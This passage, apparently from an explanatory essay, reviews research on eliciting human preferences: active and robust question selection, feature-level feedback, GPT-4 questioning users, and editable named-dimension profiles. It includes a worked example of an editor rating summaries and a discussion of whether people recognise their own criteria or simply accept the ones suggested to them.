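Expected information gain assumes that the analyst has the right dimensions and knows how people make mistakes. If the editor chooses by the number of exact figures, none of the pairs in the table tests that, and the analyst could still become increasingly confident in one of the two wrong explanations. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that selection can favour questions that look very informative under the assumed model but are not.

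Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who broke these assumptions. Some changed their weights after 20 or 30 comparisons. With ten features, active selection after the change often did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse, because it relied on earlier answers that were now misleading. Active selection also had little or no advantage when people decided by if-then rules that the model could not represent, and its advantage shrank as more features were missing from the list.

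The better of the two active methods also kept its advantage when people had fixed weights but made random mistakes in answering, even large ones, but the advantage almost disappeared when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. An editor who sometimes judges for the public digest and sometimes for lawyers would be closer to that second case.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that its method can match ordinary question selection when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. A simpler way to reduce the risk is to choose some of the questions at random. Random pairs are more likely to expose a dimension the model lacks, and they give a fairer estimate of how well it predicts everyday choices.

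### Asking which features mattered

An analyst can also ask the editor what made the difference. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines each choice with questions about individual features and a description of the ones that mattered. The method assumes that features the person leaves out were irrelevant to that choice, so it swaps their values between the two options and adds the new pair to the data with the same winner.

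This helped in simulations, especially when only one of six features mattered. The researchers also tested it with 36 people who chose between imaginary mushrooms. Those who had to compare every feature found the task harder than those who only chose. Those who described the important features did not, but with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort.

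The study does not show that people can report criteria they have never named, because the researchers told participants exactly how to score the mushrooms. The assumption about unmentioned features could be harmful for someone like the editor. Suppose she picks a summary that is briefer and less hedged, and says only that it was shorter. The method would swap the two summaries' hedging levels and record that she also prefers a briefer, more hedged summary to a longer, plainer one. With weights of (1, −2), she would make that choice only 27% of the time, so the method's added answer to the most informative question in the table would usually be wrong.

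### Letting a language model ask

Open questions do not require the analyst to list the features first. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when it is ethical to steal bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. It then predicted their judgements of new cases.

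The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote instructions instead of answering questions. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written instructions on all three tasks, although the difference for moral judgements could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions. One participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later, when shown an example ending in ".edu", accepted it as an exception that the written rule had left out.

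A language model may ask fluent questions that aren't useful. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), pairs chosen by explicitly tracking uncertainty revealed more about preferences than pairs chosen by a language model. When a language model made the predictions, open questions worked far better than pairs. Switching to the uncertainty-tracking model for predictions helped even more, although that model could not use open answers. Bose and colleagues also cite a large test in which 29% of language models' attempts to learn users' preferences led to final answers that fit those preferences worse than generic answers did.

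### Turning inferences into statements people can edit

The editor may be unable to answer an open question about her criteria but able to reject a wrong description of them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas build a set of named dimensions, use it to draw inferences from each choice, and let people correct them. They create the dimensions in five steps:

1. A program picks 100 pairs of options, ranging from similar to very different.
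2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option, or 1,000 reasons in total.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends.
4. The model judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, repeating this for many pairs and in both orders. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the consistent verdicts into a score for each option.
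5. Regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best predicts those scores.

The result is a table of directions like V in a low-rank model, but every column has a name before anyone makes a choice. For films, the names include "emotional depth" and "humor intensity". For AI responses, they include "conciseness", "clarity" and "structure", but none of the 15 is about hedging, so the editor's dislike of hedging could show up only through another dimension, perhaps clarity.

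After each choice, the system shows the three dimensions on which the options differ most, with a statement about each, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". The level in the statement comes from the option the person just picked. One group of participants could affirm or remove each statement, and another could change it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

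For each dimension, the system averages the levels the person accepted, counting removed statements as zero. It rescales these averages so that together they are as large as the weights fitted to the choices alone. The result is w̄, the weights suggested by the feedback. The final weights w are those that minimise:

−Σ ln σ(w · z) + (λ/2)|w|² + (μ/2)|w − w̄|²

Here z is the chosen option's position on the named dimensions minus the rejected option's. The sum runs over all the choices and is the usual penalty for predicting them badly. The λ term penalizes large weights, and the μ term pulls the weights towards the feedback.

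Suppose again that the shorter summary was the plainer one in every pair the editor judged, so that without feedback the small penalty gives weights of (1.5, −1.5). If she keeps every statement about hedging and removes every one about brevity, w̄ is about (0, −2.1). When μ is much larger than λ, but both are small compared with the evidence from her choices, the final weights are about (0.4, −2.6). Her feedback has determined how the weight is divided between brevity and hedging, which her choices left open. If the feedback was wrong, more pairs like the existing ones would not correct it.

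### Two experiments on moral dilemmas and films

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. They measured accuracy by leaving out one choice at a time and predicting it with a model fitted to the person's other choices.

For participants who only made choices, the named dimensions predicted better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Random directions are a weak baseline, so the researchers also tested the same number of PCA components. The named dimensions did better than these on dilemmas and about as well on films. Using readable dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, but the film result does not show that the names describe what people wanted, since unnamed components predicted about as well.

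For the other participants, the researchers compared models with and without feedback, both using the named dimensions. They calculated the gain in accuracy from feedback twice, once with settings tuned on other participants and once with the settings the system had used during the experiment. Participants also compared two profiles of their preferences, one from each model. A positive score means they preferred the profile that used their feedback.

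| Task and type of feedback | Gain with tuned settings, in points | Gain with the original settings, in points | Preference for the profile with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

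With tuned settings, feedback improved predictions in three of the four groups. It helped most when the model had few choices to learn from. But participants judged profiles made with the original settings, where feedback reliably improved accuracy in only one group. All four groups still preferred the profile that used their feedback, and the preference was strongest for films, where accuracy had hardly changed. Participants also rated the predictions of the model that used their feedback as more accurate. They may have recognised their own edits in the profile.

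### Recognising a criterion or accepting a suggestion

The main objection to this approach is that people who cannot state their criteria may accept any plausible criteria they are offered. People have defended choices they never made, and doctors have failed to recognise their own prescribing policies. The system's statements are especially easy to accept because they always fit the choice the person has just made. An editor who has picked the shorter summary will probably agree that she values conciseness, even if she picked it because it had no hedging.

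Endorsement can't resolve this objection, but accuracy on held-out choices can help. If the editor had accepted statements unrelated to her criteria, using them should not improve predictions of her other choices. The 4.5-point gain on dilemmas is therefore some evidence that people were recognising their criteria, or at least rejecting wrong ones.

Suggestion could still account for part of that gain. Participants saw the statements between choices, so someone who had just agreed that they prioritise privacy might have picked the more private option next to be consistent. The feedback would then improve predictions by changing the choices. The test also has to leave out the feedback that followed the held-out choice, because those statements reveal which option the person picked. A useful control would affirm every statement automatically. If this improved accuracy as much as people's own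 feedback did, their corrections would have added no accuracy beyond that of automatic agreement.

A more convincing test would be to predict choices the editor made before she saw any statements, or choices she makes a month later without seeing the statements again. The analyst could also mix in false statements, such as another rater's criteria. Suppose half the statements are true and she accepts 90% of those. If she also accepts 80% of the false ones, a statement she accepts is only 53% likely to be true. If she accepts 20% of the false ones, a statement she accepts is 82% likely to be true.

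Li and colleagues checked whether questioning had influenced people. Participants who had answered GPT-4's questions later judged the test cases much like those who had written their own instructions. This is reassuring, but group averages can be similar even if individuals changed in opposite directions. GPT-4's questions also left people to supply their own answers, whereas people shown a finished statement of their values only have to agree with it.

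Suggesting a criterion to someone can also lead them to adopt it. After reading that she dislikes hedging, the editor might start noticing it and rejecting hedged summaries. If she had shown no such pattern before, the statement gave her a new criterion. A developer could reasonably follow it if she still endorsed it after seeing how it changed the digest, but it would not explain her earlier choices.
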